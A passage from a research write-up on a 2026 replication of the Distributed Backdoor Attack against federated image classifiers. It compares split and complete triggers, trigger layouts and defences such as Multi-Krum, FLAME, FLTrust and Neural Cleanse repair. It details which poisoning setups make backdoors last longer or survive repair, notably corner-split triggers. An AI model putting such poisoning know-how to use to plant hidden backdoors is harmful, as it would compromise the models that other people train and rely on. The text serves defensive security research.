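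With four attackers on both sides, the comparison can match the number of poisoned images or the number of altered pixels, but not both. On MNIST, each attacker poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64. The complete trigger has 16 pixels and each piece has 4, so four attackers with the complete trigger alter 4 × 20 × 16 = 1,280 pixels per batch, while four attackers with pieces alter 320. To match that pixel count, the attackers with the complete trigger would have to poison only five images each per batch. The main comparison matches the number of poisoned images, and some extra runs match the number of pixels.

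The study comprises 875 runs. The team planned 510 in advance and added 365 after seeing the main results. The additions, which the team calls exploratory, include the runs with pieces placed far apart, the re-run of DBA's own setting and the repair tests. Each setting has five seeds. If splitting made no difference, all five would still show an effect in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, so even full agreement between seeds misses the usual 5% threshold. The team therefore reports ranges and counts of seeds instead of claiming statistical significance.

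### How much each change contributes

These are the average attack success rates in the main setting, first at the end of the attack and then after 100 rounds of honest training:

| Dataset and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% / 81.6% | 99.3% / 97.5% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
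| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% / 18.4% | 92.0% / 67.3% | 36.0% / 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% / 17.2% | 87.0% / 53.2% | 86.4% / 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% / 23.7% | 81.1% / 60.8% | 75.4% / 44.3% |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 comparisons. The average gain in each comparison ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The 83.4-point gain came from a test with 14 attackers, and the largest gain with four was 64.6 points. On CIFAR-10, four attackers with pieces of the trigger did far better than one attacker with the complete trigger, as DBA had claimed. But four attackers with the complete trigger did at least as well as those with pieces by the end of the attack, and their backdoor lasted longer.

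With the small convolutional network for MNIST, splitting the trigger lowered attack success by an average of 56.1 points at the end of the attack, mostly because of how the team set up the attack. Results varied widely from seed to seed because the model often failed to learn the backdoor at all. The team chose the number of passes that attackers make through their data by testing four attackers with the complete trigger, for whom two passes were enough on MNIST. A bar of four pixels is a weaker signal and takes longer to learn. When the attackers could make two, four or six passes, six worked best for both the complete trigger and the pieces. The pieces then did slightly better, by 1.7 points at the end of the attack and 8.7 points after 100 honest rounds. The second figure is very uncertain, since the difference in individual seeds ranged from −21.9 to +21.3 points.

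When the split and unsplit attacks had the same opportunity to tune their training, the effect of splitting the trigger ranged from a 16.5-point drop in attack success rate (ASR) to an 18.5-point gain. That gain came from a layout with the pieces far apart. With DBA's own layout, splitting usually lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 or left it about the same.

The runs in which all four attackers joined every round also test Dao and colleagues' explanation, which was about timing. In some cases, the split trigger worked better when the attackers took part together. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in MNIST's format, splitting the trigger lowered the attack's success rate on a small convolutional network by 53.8 points when the server picked attackers at random and by 20.5 points when they all took part. On MNIST the drop hardly changed, from 56.1 to 53.6 points, so timing can't be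 the whole explanation. The near-total failure on FEMNIST may also reflect too little training by the attackers, because *BackFed* used a small convolutional network there as well.

### Repeating DBA's own experiment

In DBA's single-shot attack, the attackers take turns, and each sends one enlarged update. Lian, Zeng and Wang repeated this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and also tested a version in which a single attacker sends four enlarged updates. Every version had an attack success rate of 90% to 98% after the last update.

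After 100 honest rounds, the four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had sent one update, which reproduces DBA's advantage. However, four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. They were also 12.8 points ahead of the attackers with pieces, but only 6.1 points ahead of the single attacker who had sent four updates. In this test, then, one attacker who sent four updates with the complete trigger did better than four attackers with pieces, by nearly 7 points on average.

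The comparisons with the attacker who sent one update use four seeds, because one run broke down. The team also kept its own learning rates, so this is only a partial replication. It agrees with the CIFAR-10 half of the appendix test in *DBA*, where a single attacker who sent four updates also did better than DBA. Lian and the others did not repeat the single-shot attack on MNIST, so DBA's large lead there has not yet been tested against four attackers with the complete trigger.

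The evidence that splitting the trigger helps is stronger for overlapping pieces than for separate ones. When each of the four attackers trained on two neighbouring bars, the CIFAR-10 backdoors kept 10 to 14 points more of their ASR after 100 honest rounds than those trained on single bars. They lasted about as long as backdoors trained on the complete trigger, with half as many altered pixels. The combinations used in FCBA also helped a little. With 14 attackers on CIFAR-10, giving each a different combination of pieces raised the ASR by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and by 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds, compared with giving all 14 the complete trigger. Going from one attacker to 14 had added 48.7 and 58.2 points at those two times.

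### What a network learns from the pieces

DBA's design suggests that the shared model joins the pieces into one trigger, and that no piece is strong enough to work alone. Lian, Zeng and Wang tested whether trained networks behave this way by measuring the attack success rate of all 15 combinations of one to four bars.

The best single bar reached a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR in networks trained on pieces, compared with 19% in networks trained on the complete trigger. One bar alone had an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 networks trained on pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the complete trigger. Splitting the trigger therefore tends to create several triggers that work fairly well alone. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could often use a single bar of six pixels instead of all 24, and the attack would succeed almost as often.

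The team also looked for networks that respond only to the complete trigger, meaning an ASR of at least 80% with all four bars and at most 20% with any smaller combination. No network met both thresholds, not even those trained on the complete trigger.

Xie and colleagues had reported that the complete trigger could work well even when some of its pieces did not. The 2026 results don't contradict this, because the 86% is for the best of the four bars and the others may be much weaker. But the results do suggest that DBA's picture of a handwritten 4 whose classification changes only when all four bars are present is a poor guide to what most of these networks learn.

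### Close together or in the corners

Lian, Zeng and Wang also moved DBA's bars further apart on CIFAR-10 and compared pieces with the complete trigger in each layout, always with four attackers. These are the effects of splitting on a ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds:

| Layout | Effect of splitting on ASR |
|---|---|
| DBA's layout, bars 3 pixels apart | −9.6 points |
| Bars 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
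| One bar in each corner of the image | +16.6 points |

Moving the bars to the corners raised the ASR of the complete trigger by only 2.3 points, but that of the split trigger by 28.5. With the bars in the corners, splitting also raised the ASR on VGG-11 (by 10.0 points), on grey copies of the CIFAR-10 images (18.5) and on traffic signs (2.6), in every seed. For the ResNet-18, splitting the trigger in the corners added nearly half as much as the 36.0 points that the extra attackers added in DBA's layout, so layout can matter a good deal.

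In 2020, Xie and colleagues found the opposite. With one bar in each corner, their attack had a low ASR on all three image datasets, straight after the attack and later. They suggested that a convolutional network might fail to recognise four distant bars as one trigger because it examines small neighbourhoods of the image. They also found that the backdoor faded sooner in CIFAR-10 networks when there was no gap between the bars, and recommended leaving some space.

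The 2026 study also has bad results for the corners, on small convolutional networks. On MNIST, splitting cost 63.0 points at the end of the attack and 35.1 points after 100 honest rounds. The corner experiments differ in several ways:

| | Xie and colleagues | Lian, Zeng and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per attacker | One, enlarged 100 times | About 20, not enlarged |
| Attackers' passes through their data, MNIST | 10 | 2 |
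| Attackers' passes through their data, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 6 |
| Attackers' learning rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Comparison with the complete trigger in the corners | No | Yes |
| Result on MNIST | Low ASR | Splitting hurts |
| Result on CIFAR-10 | Low ASR | Splitting helps |

Too little training by the attackers may explain the 2026 MNIST losses, since more training passes removed most of the loss when the bars were close together. The team did not repeat the corner runs with more passes. But too little training can't explain DBA's failure on MNIST, where the attackers made ten passes.

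The 2020 explanation doesn't fit the 2026 CIFAR-10 results well, because the corner layout worked there even though those networks were also convolutional. A network also doesn't have to connect distant bars if it responds to each one separately.

The conflict on CIFAR-10 could come from how the attackers deliver their updates. When an attacker sends an update enlarged 100 times, its own model almost replaces the shared one. The fourth attacker's training can therefore erase the response to the first three bars. The model may detect neighbouring bars with some of the same filters, so that training on one preserves its response to the others, but not to a bar in a distant corner. This is only a guess, since Lian, Zeng and Wang tried enlarged updates only with DBA's compact layout. A run with enlarged updates and bars in the corners would test it directly.

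It is also unclear why a split trigger works well in the corners. Moving the bars there changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, and the study does not test the two changes separately.

### Filtering the attackers' updates

Xie and colleagues also claimed that DBA gets past defences more easily than a single attacker does. Lian, Zeng and Wang tested this with the same four attackers on both sides of the comparison, against three defences that evaluate each update before the server combines them.

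Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours and averages them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced the score behind it. If n participants send updates V and the server expects at most f attackers, the score of update i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Vᵢ. With ten updates and f = 2, each update's score depends on its six nearest neighbours, and the server in the 2026 tests kept the eight updates with the lowest scores. Counting only near neighbours matters because attackers could otherwise work together. Some could send extreme updates that drag the overall centre away from the honest ones, and another could place its update exactly at the new centre and win.

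*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, February 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It shows that the squared distance between Multi-Krum's result and the average of the honest updates is at most a constant times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. For ten updates, two attackers and eight updates kept, the formula gives a constant of about 4.4. This limits how far attackers can push the model in one round. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, especially if the honest updates vary a lot, because a small push in the right direction may be enough.

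*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) groups the participants' updates by direction and discards those that point away from the rest. It then shrinks unusually large updates and adds random noise to the combined model. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, trains on it, and weights each participant's update by how well it agrees with the server's own.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all three defences kept the ASR below 3%, with or without splitting. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at the end of the attack:

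| Defence | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, pieces | Poisoned updates accepted, complete trigger | Poisoned updates accepted, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past any of the three defences. A simpler defence, which limits the size of every update and adds a little noise, left the attack success rate at 71.5% for the complete trigger and 60.7% for the split trigger.

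The CIFAR-10 figures come from a second attempt. The team's first program also passed running statistics from the networks' normalisation layers through the defences, which spoiled the results and made every FLAME run on the ResNet-18 crash. After the correction, the share of poisoned updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

*DBA* had tested its attack against RFA and FoolsGold, two defences that the 2026 study did not include. Dao and colleagues tested both defences with the same share of attackers for the complete and split triggers. On CIFAR-10, the complete trigger had an ASR of 81.0% under RFA and 86.5% under FoolsGold, compared with 61.6% and 22.6% for the split trigger. DBA's apparent ability to evade these defences therefore probably also came from its larger number of attackers.

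Neither study shows that the defences are reliable. In *BackFed*, FLAME left the complete trigger with an ASR of 84.2%, perhaps because there were more attackers and each poisoned more images per batch. Multi-Krum did much better, at 12.2%, but the server was given the number of poisoned updates to expect in each round. Krum, which keeps only the best-scoring update, failed on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 75.8%, when the attackers all sent enlarged updates in the same round. Those updates lay far from the honest ones but close to each other. The 2026 study also tested its filters only against DBA's compact layout, so nobody knows whether a trigger split between the corners would get past them more easily.

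### Repairing the shared model

If single pieces work as triggers, a repair that removes the complete trigger might leave one of them behind. Lian, Zeng and Wang checked this on CIFAR-10 by repairing the finished networks with 100 clean images. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning barely changed the ASR and cost about 5 points of clean accuracy. Unlearning with a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse worked better, but clean accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 points. These are the complete trigger's success rates before and after that repair:

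| Network and layout | Trained on the complete trigger | Trained on pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% |
| VGG-11, compact | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% |

No piece kept an ASR of 50% or more in any network after the complete trigger had fallen below 20%, so the feared failure did not occur. The split backdoors were slightly easier to remove than the complete ones when the bars were close together, but much harder when the bars were in the corners. There, the split trigger kept 23.0 points more of its ASR than the complete one, and its lead ranged from 13.0 to 47.7 points across the seeds. Before the repair, it had led by only about 7 points.

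All these backdoors survived unlearning better than those in the original Neural Cleanse tests, where it brought the ASR below 7%. The 100 images used for unlearning may be too few, since the original tests used a tenth of the training set or all of it.

The responses that remain after the repair also seem to add up. The best single corner bar worked on only 11.2% of images on average, but all four together worked on 58.4%. Neural Cleanse recovers one trigger at a time, and that trigger may cover only some of the corners. Repeating the search and the repair, as Neural Cleanse did for a network with several triggers, might also work on a trigger split between the corners, but the 2026 study tried only one configuration of each repair.
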